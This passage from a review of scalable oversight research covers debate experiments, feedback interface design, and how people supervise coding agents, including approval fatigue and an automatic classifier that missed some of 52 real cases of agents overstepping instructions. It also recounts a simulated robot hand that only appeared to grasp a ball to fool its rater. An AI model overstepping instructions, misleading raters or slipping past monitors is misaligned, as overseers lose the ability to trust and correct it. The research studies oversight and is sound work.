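Shi and colleagues have no record of assigning raters to the conditions at random, which weakens their comparison. Sonnet also had no search tool when it suggested answers, although it had one when tested alone on factual questions. This may help explain why panels did 26.3 points worse with its suggestions on one set of those questions. Still, in both Shi and colleagues' study and Xu, Dahmani and colleagues' study, people benefited mainly by adopting correct answers from the AI.

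The obvious remedy is routing, which sends each case either to the AI or to a person who judges it without help. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. Even when they picked the best-performing rule for each combination, routing scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. The rules often missed people's corrections in cases of deception and unsafe behaviour, where the AI could be confident and wrong.

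### Critiques

A critique points to possible faults and leaves the judge to decide whether they are real. In the best-known test, a 2024 OpenAI study, a model called CriticGPT looked for bugs in code. As Jain and colleagues summarize it, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

A critic that reports more faults will usually find more of the real ones but also invent more. Checking an invented fault can take as long as checking a real one, so a thorough critic may use up the attention it was supposed to save. In principle, people can help by rejecting the invented faults, if they can tell them from real ones.

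Recent critique experiments with human judges seem to be rare. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a very small one, in which four reviewers rated a conference paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. An experiment on one conference paper can't show which scores were better. But if sharing a critique does make reviewers' scores more similar, their opinions are no longer independent.

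### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose, so that honesty would be the winning strategy even when the judge couldn't have found the answer alone.

Early results were mixed. In 2022, short debates didn't help people answer difficult questions about long texts. In 2023, judges did better with debate than with a single adviser, but the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't see. When debaters didn't have that advantage, a 2024 study with AI judges found no consistent benefit over letting the judge answer directly. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, raters who saw two opposing AI reports scored 64.9%, slightly below the 67.3% of those without help. They didn't over-rely on the AI, nor did they benefit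 when it was right. The reports were long, and some raters may have ignored them.

A more recent experiment had more favourable results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked each of 507 people to choose between a true and a false statement about a little-known development in science or technology. They arranged for about half to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably get a question about 1970s aviation policy wrong.

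Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words, so a debate took perhaps two or three minutes to read. In the main debate group, the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In another group, judges questioned a single Claude adviser that argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within what chance could produce.

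The gain from debate may be smaller than 16 points. The main debate group started about ten points below the other groups, so it had more room to improve. It finished about nine points above the single-adviser group, a gap that could easily arise by chance in groups of this size. Another group read debates and then discussed them with other people. Reading the debates raised this group's accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%, and the discussion didn't raise it further. The gain from reading wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests, but it makes a real benefit more likely. Combining judges' separate answers in a vote weighted by confidence gave the best result, 65.3%.

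Debate corrected some false beliefs, but it didn't make people better judges than AI. GPT-5.2 was right 84.9% of the time when given the same statements without a debate or a planted belief. This comparison puts the human judges at a disadvantage, since about half of them started with a mistaken belief. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 reached 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. AI judges are therefore a poor substitute for people in experiments on debate.

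In a similar test within their own experiment, Recchia and colleagues had half of their participants read arguments for both answers before talking to the model. Those participants scored 73%, compared with 69% for the rest, and did noticeably better when the model was wrong. The overall difference wasn't significant, but the results suggest that reading arguments for both sides makes people less ready to accept a wrong answer.

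### Truth against persuasion

A judge's accuracy can be a misleading measure of an oversight method. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) imagine a judge who believes whatever the AI chooses to argue. Today's models usually argue for the right answer on easy questions, so this judge would score very well while providing no oversight.

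Their alternative is to measure how much better an AI does by telling the truth. They have the AI argue for the true answer and, separately, for the false one, and record how strongly the judge ends up believing it each time. The agent score difference is

ASD = log(belief in the AI when it is honest) − log(belief in the AI when it lies)

If the judge gives an honest AI a probability of 0.8 and a lying one 0.6, the natural logarithms of those probabilities differ by about 0.29. A judge who believes everything gives both a probability of 1, so the difference is zero.

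Accuracy and ASD can favour different methods. Suppose a second method makes the AI more persuasive, so that the judge gives the AI's answer a probability of 0.9 when the AI is honest and 0.85 when it lies. The ASD is then only 0.06. If the AI is honest nine times in ten, the judge would give the true answer an average probability of about 0.83, compared with 0.76 under the first method. The second method therefore looks better on accuracy, but training an AI with it would reward lying almost as much as honesty.

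Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested several ways of assisting a judge on 100 school mathematics problems. The judge had no calculator, but some of the AI systems did. Debate gave correct answers the largest advantage. This advantage was larger when the debaters were more persuasive, which is encouraging if the pattern continues with stronger models. Hearing one argument was no better than letting the judge answer alone, and a conversation with a single adviser was worse.

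The judge in all these tests was GPT-4o-mini, so the results don't show how people would respond. Carro and colleagues' experiment gives a good reason not to assume that people would respond the same way. The benchmark also relies on asking today's models to lie, and a model told to lie may be much less convincing than one that has learned to deceive. The measure would work just as well with human judges, although each question would need different people for the honest and dishonest versions.

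### Interpreting feedback from a mistaken judge

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting a judge's feedback in light of the judge's mistaken beliefs, without correcting those beliefs. Their example is the simulated robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball. When the rater approves, ordinary training rewards what the hand actually did. If developers knew the rater believed the hand had grasped the ball, they could treat the approval as praise for grasping.

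In Lang and Forré's theory, people think about behaviour in terms of features, such as "the hand grasped the ball" or "the movement was smooth". Each feature has a value to the person, which developers want to discover. The person's score depends on the features they believe are present:

score given = sum of (believed strength of each feature × its value)

The real worth of the behaviour depends on the features that are actually present:

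true worth = sum of (actual strength of each feature × its value)

Suppose a rater gives one clip 10 points, believing that the hand grasped the ball smoothly. They give a second clip 7 points, believing that the hand grasped the ball but moved jerkily. Grasping is then worth 7 points and smoothness 3. If the hand in the first clip moved smoothly but never touched the ball, that clip should have scored 3.

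The calculation requires developers to know which features the rater thinks in terms of, how strongly the rater believes each one is present in each clip, and how strongly it is actually present. They must also assume that the values simply add up. A simulator records whether the hand touched the ball, but for a long research report, finding out what the AI actually did may be most of the original problem.

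Even with all this information, the rater's values can stay ambiguous. If the rater had seen only the first clip, the feedback couldn't show whether grasping was worth 10 and smoothness nothing, or the other way round. The ambiguity disappears if scaling, adding and subtracting the combinations of features the rater believes they have seen can produce every combination that can really occur. Two features that always occur together in reality don't need separating, because no behaviour would depend on the difference.

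Features that the rater never notices are harder to handle. If someone never suspects that a medical summary leaves out a dose, developers can't calculate from their scores how bad that omission would be. Developers would have to show the rater some cases where the omission is obvious.

Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly. They prove that a different model of those beliefs can replace the true one if it can represent every set of values and scores that the true one allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, which may contain most of the concepts people use. But a richer set of concepts would probably require more varied feedback to determine all the values. The proposal is theoretical, and they present it as a starting point for experiments.

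A simple version might already be practical for some tasks. Developers could ask raters for a score and also ask what they think happened, such as whether the hand grasped the ball, then compare the answers with the simulator's record. This would take more of each rater's time, but it would separate ratings that reflect a preference from those that reflect a misunderstanding.

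## Design studies of the interface through which feedback is given

Asking raters what they think happened, as well as for a score, changes the feedback interface. Danqing Shi (2026) argues in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* that alignment researchers treat such interfaces as an implementation detail, even though they affect how good the feedback is and how quickly people can give it. Only a few experiments have tested this with people. They suggest that people can make more comparisons per hour when they see many outputs together, and that the best answer format depends partly on how long people have to keep working. It is much less certain that AI systems trained on this feedback turn out better.

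### Five stages from output to label

Shi's reference model divides the path from an AI system's output to a recorded label into five stages:

1. **Data sampling.** The interface picks which outputs to show. Shi recommends picking the most informative ones, though in some training experiments this did no better than random choice.
2. **Visual transformation.** Software turns the outputs into something easier to judge. Reading and running two long programs takes a lot of effort, for example, so another AI model might process them first.
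3. **Interactive display.** The screen shows the result, usually with a link back to the original output.
4. **Analysis and interaction.** The person explores and compares the outputs before deciding.
5. **Feedback.** The interface records the decision in a form that developers can use for training.

Shi sorted six existing interfaces, including DxHF, by these stages. The interfaces differ a lot in what people see and do, but in the last stage all six store preferences between pairs, even when people have ranked a whole list. That stage therefore seems the least explored, and Shi suggests that future interfaces could also collect ratings, corrections, demonstrations and descriptions.

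Shi doesn't test whether following the model improves feedback. The model may be most useful for working out why feedback went wrong. If raters keep missing wrong doses in medical summaries, perhaps nobody sampled such cases, or the display made the dose hard to find, or the form had no place to report the error. Each fault needs a different repair, and Cao's general advice to treat alignment as interface engineering doesn't distinguish between them.

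### Agreeing on the goal and the process

Shi's model is about judging outputs. Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive AI Alignment*, a paper first released in 2023, treat this as one of three things that a user and an AI system have to agree on. Their example is a user who asks a coding assistant to "Write a TODO app":

- **Specification alignment** is agreement on the goal. The assistant might reply that it will write the app in JavaScript and let users add and delete items.
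- **Process alignment** is agreement on the method, such as which code libraries to use.
- **Evaluation alignment** means helping the user to check the result, for instance by running the app in a safe test environment. A stronger version also helps the user to understand the code.

A labeller who misunderstands what the user wanted may judge the answers carefully and confidently against the wrong goal, however well the interface displays them. OpenAI's labellers in 2022 had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what each user wanted, and OpenAI told them to skip requests that were very unclear.

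Terry and colleagues also recommend that the user confirm the system's interpretation before it takes an action that is costly, unsafe or impossible to undo, which is one purpose of approval screens for AI agents. Otherwise it can be quicker to let the system act and then correct it. *SPEAR* (2026) extends the three kinds of agreement to agents and adds the aim of calibrated reliance, which means that people trust a system about as much as it deserves. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) points out that a model can give correct answers and still fail at evaluation alignment if its users cannot verify them.

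### How many answers to show

The best-known feedback interface is the one OpenAI built for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how labellers first scored each response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about specific problems, such as harmful advice. They then ranked all the responses to the prompt, between four and nine, from best to worst.

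A single ranking of nine answers covers all 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs, but the 36 labels aren't independent. Someone who puts A above B and B above C has also put A above C. There are 9! = 362,880 ways to order nine answers, so a full ranking carries at most log₂ 362,880, or about 18.5 bits, compared with up to 36 bits for 36 independent two-way choices.

| Answers shown | Pairs | Most information in a full ranking (bits) | Bits per answer read |
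|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 36 | 18.5 | 2.1 |

The last column is a good reason to show more than two answers, especially if labellers spend most of their time reading. The figures are upper limits for rankings without ties. OpenAI encouraged ties between similar answers, which raises the limit for nine answers to about 22.8 bits, but dropped the tied pairs from training. Labellers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, so real rankings carry much less information. Errors within a ranking are also correlated, since a labeller who misreads one of nine answers can get all eight of its pairs wrong.

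This dependence between pairs made the reward model overfit when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. Each answer could appear in as many as eight separate updates, and in a single pass the model fitted its training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together solved this. It also reduced computation, because the model had to process each answer only once.

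Ouyang and colleagues used rankings to speed up data collection, but they report no experiment that compared the speed of ranking with that of judging single pairs, or ranking four answers with ranking nine. Anyone ranking nine long answers has to remember or reread most of them, so the best number of answers to rank at once is probably smaller for long answers than for short ones.

Scoring each answer separately shows how good it is on its own, which a ranking can't. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a newer platform with the same two steps. Annotators first check each answer against minimum standards for factual accuracy, safety and format, then compare the answers side by side.

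OpenAI also stopped asking labellers whether a single answer was potentially harmful, because this required them to speculate about how people would use the answer. It instead asked about things labellers could see in the answer, such as sexual or violent content.

### Comparing groups of clips

In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) built an interface for comparing whole groups of video clips of simulated robots. The program sorts similar movements into nested clusters and displays them in a radial chart, with single clips in the inner ring and larger groups further out.

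The user clicks on two groups, watches their clips side by side, removes or moves any that don't belong, and picks the group that is closer to the goal. Coloured lines across the chart mark earlier comparisons, and grey lines mark suggested new ones, chosen where the predictions of three reward models differ most. The chart doesn't show the reward models' predicted scores, because these might influence the user.

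The program turns each judgement into several labels. From groups of m and n clips, it draws max(m, n) pairs, so that every clip appears at least once. Two groups of eight give eight pairs. An earlier system by other researchers used all 64 possible pairs, but when Kompatscher and colleagues tried this, the robots often got stuck on mediocre behaviour, so here too extra pairs from the same judgement did not help.

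Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning tested the interface. Each trained a one-legged robot to hop forward, once by comparing groups and once by comparing pairs, with 21 minutes for feedback each time. They recorded 86.7% more preferences with groups than with pairs, and the share of wrong preferences was 10.8% with groups and 12.8% with pairs. The robots' average final reward was 1,043 with groups and 648 with pairs. Groups gave the better result for seven of the ten people, but the difference in reward was not statistically significant.

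The 86.7% probably overstates the gain in information, because it counts every pair the program derived from a group verdict. Participants found the group interface harder to use, although most thought it more efficient. The participant who trained the best robot described comparing pairs as "less cognitively demanding". In a later summary, Shi credits the group interface with reducing cognitive load, which doesn't fit these comments.

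The paper's headline improvement of 69.34% comes from a simulation in which a program stood in for the user on six tasks, with five runs of each. In the interactive condition, the program picked groups by their true reward and spread its comparisons evenly from the worst behaviour to the best. Real users have a rough idea of which clips are better, but they don't know the exact scores.

The figure also seems to be a difference on a rescaled score, not a percentage of the reward. The paper reports a gain over pairs of 69.34% for groups picked by the simulated user and 41.3% for groups picked by the algorithm, and the 28.04% gap it gives is the first number minus the second. In the original units, the gain ranged from about 1% on two tasks to more than sixfold for a walking robot, whose results varied widely between runs.

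In a further simulation, every method supplied the same number of preferences. Groups picked by the algorithm now did worse than pairs (p = 0.035), while groups picked by the simulated user still did better, though not significantly (p = 0.08). The advantage of groups therefore seems to come partly from producing more preferences and partly from a user who knows which comparisons are worth making.

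Short clips suit this design because people can watch several at once. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend showing fewer than 200 behaviours per round. They doubt that the chart would work for language models, which have a far larger range of possible outputs.

### Choosing, correcting or criticizing

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse AI Feedback For Large Language Model Alignment*, propose choosing among preferences, corrections and critiques according to how uncertain a model is about each problem. A preference doesn't include the reason for it, while a correction shows a better answer and a critique explains what to change.

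The researchers measured uncertainty by perplexity, which is higher when a model finds the words of its own answer harder to predict. They divided 30,000 problems into three equal groups by uncertainty. For the least uncertain third, the model received a critique and rewrote its answer. For the middle third, it received a corrected answer. For the most uncertain third, it wrote two answers and received a preference between them. In a pilot with 500 problems, these forms of feedback had the highest estimated information gain for each level of uncertainty.

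All three forms became pairs for training, with the rewritten or corrected answer preferred to the original. A separate reward model scored the results of DPO:

| Feedback used for training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Critiques only | 0.689 |
| Corrections only | 0.694 |
| Preferences only | 0.798 |
| A random form for each problem | 0.724 |
| All three forms for every problem | 0.671 |
| Critique, correction and preference for low, medium and high uncertainty | 1.010 |
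| Preference, critique and correction for low, medium and high uncertainty | 0.890 |

The matched forms won by a clear margin, even against three times as much feedback of mixed kinds. The automatic scoring has a weakness, however, because the same reward model had helped to select the matching in the pilot. The human judgements are more reassuring. Six language researchers compared answers to 300 test questions and preferred the matched version 51.4% of the time and preferences alone 19.1% of the time.

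In the last row of the table, every level has a different form from the recommended one, yet this arrangement came second among the six possible. The theory behind the matching may therefore explain only part of why the matching works.

All of the training feedback came from GPT-3.5, not from people. An AI can write a critique almost as easily as it can pick an answer, but a person usually needs much longer. In the pilot, critiques had only a slight advantage on the least uncertain problems, so a quick preference might well be a better use of a person's time on those problems. Perplexity also measures difficulty for the model, not for a person.

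### Half an hour of feedback

People get tired when giving feedback, and *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback* (Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues, University of Florida, 2026) measured how their feedback changes during a session. Participants watched up to 100 short videos in 30 minutes and checked a written description of each one. Half the descriptions contained errors.

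Each participant used one of four input methods throughout. Suppose the description reads "Person carries bags of books up the stairs" but the person is carrying paper towels. One group would answer "no", and another would mark the words "bags of books". A third would replace those words with "paper towels", and the fourth could rewrite the whole sentence. The researchers excluded 13 people with low scores and analysed data from the remaining 136.

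Yes-or-no answers were the fastest, followed by marking errors. Correcting errors and writing free text took the longest. Everyone sped up during the session, mostly after the first quarter. Free text scored highest for quality in the first three quarters but fell below marking and correcting in the last. By then, people were also writing free text faster than others were making corrections.

Shahriari and colleagues suggest that fatigue or boredom caused the fall within the free-text group. The time limit may also have contributed, because 100 videos in 30 minutes leaves 18 seconds for each, and people who began with long answers may have had to hurry. The quality scores aren't fully comparable between methods, since free text could earn extra points for added details while a yes-or-no answer was either right or wrong. This makes the differences between groups less convincing than the fall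 within the free-text group.

A rough calculation suggests when marking the wrong parts of a description is worth the extra time. If a description has four parts, each equally likely to be wrong, and errors occur in the same mix as in the study, a perfect yes-or-no answer provides 1 bit of information and perfect marking provides about 2.6 bits. Marking would then provide more information per minute if it took less than about 2.6 times as long.

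The researchers also trained two video models on the feedback. In some versions, another language model, Llama 3, first rewrote the short answers as full sentences:

| Feedback | LLaVA-NeXT-Video, as given | LLaVA-NeXT-Video, rewritten | Video-LLaVA, as given | Video-LLaVA, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | – | 40% | – |
| Yes or no | 80% | 78% | 65% | 26% |
| Marked errors | 80% | 76% | 57% | 39% |
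| Corrections | 84% | 85% | 68% | 82% |
| Free text | 90% | – | 75% | – |

Free text gave the highest accuracy of the four methods when the feedback was used as people had entered it, but the test set contained only ten videos. The models' prompts also included the participant's feedback, so a model could do well partly by repeating the participant's verdict. These results are too weak to show which form of feedback trains a better model.

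The effect of rewriting is easier to believe because it has an obvious explanation. A correction contains everything Llama 3 needs to write an accurate sentence. When the feedback was only "no", which doesn't identify the error, the model often produced a plausible but false description.

### Design choices with some support

Most of the choices that these studies support have evidence from only one or two settings.

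| Design choice | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Show several short outputs together | Rankings carry more bits per answer read, and Kompatscher and colleagues recorded more preferences in the same time | Ten users, and no significant gain in reward |
| Treat pairs from one judgement as a unit, or use fewer of them | Ouyang and colleagues stopped a reward model from overfitting, and Kompatscher and colleagues avoided poor policies | Little published detail on how much it helps elsewhere |
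| Let people choose some comparisons themselves | Choices by a simulated user beat the algorithm's choices when the number of preferences was equal | The simulated user knew the true reward |
| Use free text in short sessions, and marking or correcting in longer ones | Shahriari and colleagues saw free-text quality fall late in the session | One task, students, and a strict time limit |
| Vary the form of feedback with the problem | Yu and colleagues got better results than with any single form | An AI gave all the feedback |

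Two teams score answers separately before comparing them, but neither has tested this against comparison alone, so it isn't in the table. It still seems sensible wherever the best answer can be unacceptable.

### What an interface can distort

Any step that makes outputs easier to judge can also remove information the rater needs. Shi suggests that AI models could summarize long outputs and mark possible problems. If the summaries mention 70% of the serious errors in a set of reports, raters who read only the summaries can catch at most 70% of those errors. Training on their ratings could also reward a system for making the kinds of error that the summaries leave out.

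Raters may not use a link to the original, so developers could have raters judge a random sample of outputs in full and compare the results with judgements of the summaries. Terry and colleagues describe a spreadsheet tool that converts AI-written code into readable steps by fixed rules, so that users can check and edit what the code will do. These steps are easier to trust than a summary written by a language model, which has no fixed relation to the original.

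Extra context can mislead raters too. The platform in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* shows annotators an analysis of what the user wanted, written by the model being trained. This may save time, but if the analysis is wrong about the request, the model's answer will probably contain the same mistake, and the annotator may accept both.

Suggested comparisons steer users' attention less visibly. Kompatscher and colleagues asked participants to follow the program's suggestions two-thirds of the time. The program clusters clips by how the robots move, which may not match what the user cares about. If one of eight similar clips shows something dangerous and the user misses it, preferring the group will label that clip as preferred too. Including some randomly chosen single pairs would provide a check on this.

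The instructions given to labellers also affect the labels. OpenAI told its labellers to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A labeller could reasonably rank the same answers differently under the two sets of instructions, so a dataset of rankings is hard to interpret without knowing which instructions the labellers were given.

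### From small studies to labelling teams

Large companies use full-time annotators, according to *Users as Annotators* (2025). The studies of groupwise comparison and input methods instead relied on ten specialists and 136 volunteers who received course credit. For InstructGPT, OpenAI screened and trained about 40 contractors and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Practice might make a complicated chart easier for such a team to use, but weeks of repetitive work could be more tiring than half an hour of it.

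Researchers also tend to exclude careless participants. Shahriari and colleagues excluded anyone whose average quality was below 60%, and Shi and colleagues' DxHF study excluded people who spent less than ten seconds per response. An interface that works for attentive people may fail with inattentive ones, particularly if it turns one careless click into eight labels. The problem is greater when feedback comes from a product's ordinary users, whom nobody has screened. *Users as Annotators* proposes estimating how attentive each user is from their answers and filtering the data accordingly.

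A stronger test would randomly assign members of an existing labelling team to different interfaces for several weeks, with the same paid hours for each. Researchers could then train a reward model on each group's labels and compare the models on cases that experts had judged separately.

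## Observations of people supervising deployed AI agents

Most people who use AI systems aren't paid labellers. They seldom volunteer feedback, and they nearly always say yes when an AI agent asks them to approve an action. Usage records show both patterns clearly, but they are much weaker evidence of how well people are judging.

### How little feedback people volunteer

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a team from Adobe and Johns Hopkins University, report in *Feedback by Design* that 38,992 of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations contained user feedback. They report this as 3.89%, but the two numbers give 3.82%.

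Sharma and colleagues credit their count of conversations with feedback to a dataset that Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *WildFeedback*. Shi, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 search real conversations for remarks that showed satisfaction, such as "thank you", or dissatisfaction, such as "revise it". They report a much higher share, about 12.8% of 148,715 conversations. They included only conversations with more than one turn, which raises the share because someone who leaves after the first answer can't comment on it. That doesn't explain the whole difference, because 12.8% of 148,715 is about 19,000 conversations, half the number that Sharma and colleagues give. The rate depends on what counts as feedback and as a conversation, but both reported rates are low.

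The people who comment aren't a random sample. Dissatisfaction appeared in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447, so people seem to speak up mainly when something has gone wrong. Silence is hard to interpret because the user may be satisfied, may have given up, or may not have noticed the mistake.

Even 3.8% of a million conversations is more feedback than many paid labelling projects collect. The content of the feedback may be a bigger problem than the quantity, since a remark like "wrong" doesn't identify the error. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular chatbot users and found four barriers to better feedback. The chatbot lost track of what users had already told it, users couldn't tell whether it had understood a correction, they struggled to put a fault into words, and typing out the details didn't seem worth the effort.

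The team then built an interface that lets people comment on a highlighted passage, get help with wording a complaint and compare versions side by side. Twenty people did one set of tasks with it and another with ordinary ChatGPT. Adobe's *Feedback by design* (2026) reports that the share of feedback that referred to the user's goal rose from 32% with ChatGPT to 58% with the new interface, and the average length per turn rose from 242 to 585 characters. Participants also found the new interface more mentally demanding, and users in a hurry may not accept the extra effort as participants did in the study.

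### Approving nearly everything

An agent that can delete files shouldn't rely on users to volunteer comments, so many agents ask for approval before acting. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked by default before running a command or changing a file. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and warned of "approval fatigue", where people stop paying attention to what they approve. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. The rise may not mean much, because the users, the models and the kinds of request could all have changed.

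A high approval rate can come from careless review or from sound requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful and 20 are harmless but unwanted. A perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves 97%. A reviewer who rejects 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but on average lets through 9.7 of the 10 harmful ones.

Anthropic leans towards the first explanation, though it accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Its best evidence from ordinary use is that people reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which shows they are willing to say no. But people can reject a plan for many reasons besides danger, and doing so is a normal way to ask for a different one. The gap between 39% and 3% therefore doesn't measure how much attention people pay to single commands.

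Users also change their settings to see fewer requests, and the 97% figure covers only the requests they still see. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that automatically allowed some shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks turned off.

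*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), another Anthropic study, found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

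This change could be sensible, or people could be growing complacent and noticing problems only once they become obvious. Manual approval was the default, so according to the study, part of the rise may come from people finding the setting they had wanted all along. People who stay for hundreds of sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

Watching for trouble gets harder as agents work for longer without stopping. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports from the same study that the typical stretch of work stayed at around 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

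### One dangerous command

To measure whether people pay attention to approval requests, researchers need to know which requests are bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who believed they were taking part in an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time.

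Anthropic also ran the same commands past auto mode, a system in which an AI classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Its published totals imply these results:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode blocked 89% of the 1,053 commands. Requiring approval from both a tester and auto mode would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so the testers would have added about half a percentage point. They caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, which suggests that the commands auto mode missed were also harder for people to catch.

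Detection also fell during the session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue, although testers who reached 50 requests may have differed from those who didn't.

The experiment probably understates how well people supervise agents at work. The testers used an environment set up for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so some may have read the command and decided it didn't matter. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default. But even if people caught three times as many such commands in their own projects, they would still miss more than half.

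### When automatic review took over

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026. Anthropic describes three levels of review:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching text, go ahead without review, as do those covered by a user's narrower rules.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because programmers can inspect and undo them later.
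3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and changes outside the project.

The classifier has a fast first stage that leans towards blocking and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first one flags. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer approach. The person takes over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session.

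On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full system wrongly blocked 0.4%. But the full system also missed more of the 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped its instructions, 17% compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic said at the time that switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. The later experiment suggests that few people review that carefully.

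Real sessions give some support for automatic review, but they don't test it fairly. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The rates across all sessions could also be quite different if the safety systems flag sessions more readily in one mode than in the other.

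At business customers that adopted auto mode, the people who used it submitted about 25% more code changes for review. People who like to work quickly may be more likely to turn it on, so some of that difference probably existed already. Even if auto mode caused all of it, someone has to review the extra changes.

### More sessions spent managing agents

Anthropic's staff are an early example of where supervising agents may lead. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate that agents worked six hours in August for every hour that employees worked, and call human attention the bottleneck on agents' output. In *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) highlights the report's findings that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person, and that the share of employees' interactive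 sessions devoted to "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%.

Meta-work includes planning and reviewing for other agents, monitoring them, and writing reusable instructions. An automatic classifier estimated the 22% figure from a sample of one-line conversation summaries, so it is a share of sessions, not working hours. It also combines supervision with building tools that might reduce supervision later. The waiting time is ambiguous too, because it could include both time the user spends carefully reading the agent's work and time spent on other things, such as email.

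Engineers can't read everything their agents produce. Hochstein (2026), a software engineer who writes about complex systems, goes through the report's estimates in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*. At 250 words a minute, it would take 12 hours to read what a marketing employee's agents produce in a week. For engineering and research, it would take 424 hours, more than the 168 hours in a week. An engineer who read for ten hours a week would cover about 2% of the output. Much of it probably doesn't need to be read, but someone still has to choose which part to read.

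The agents do little to help with that decision. One engineer compared them to children who treat an unopened juice box and a bleeding finger as equal emergencies. Hochstein connects this to an old finding about automation, that a machine needs some model of what people are doing to judge when to interrupt them. Some employees have built an agent to sort the requests from their other agents, which saves attention but adds another system to check.

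### Whether supervision wears people down

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way companies design agents damages the abilities people need to supervise them. Users have to get a job done and guard against the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can follow, then interrupts to ask for permission, so people take shortcuts. The longer they rely on the agent, the less practice they get at the work they are supposed to judge.

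The argument builds on what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called the irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over, yet the operator is most likely to be needed in rare, difficult cases. In later experiments, people who only monitored a system lost track of its state and performed worse when they had to step in.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also cite newer studies. One observational study found signs that doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies lost some of their skill. In another study, people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions. Experienced developers overseeing coding agents relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

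These studies support parts of the argument better than the whole. The work on automation is decades old and covers many settings, but most of the newer evidence concerns chatbots, medical images or people's own accounts of losing focus. Weaker brain connectivity during essay writing doesn't show that someone is worse at catching errors. In Anthropic's experiment, detection fell within a session, which a break might reverse, whereas loss of skill would develop over months. To test for loss of skill, researchers would have to follow people who supervise agents and regularly ask them to find errors without help.

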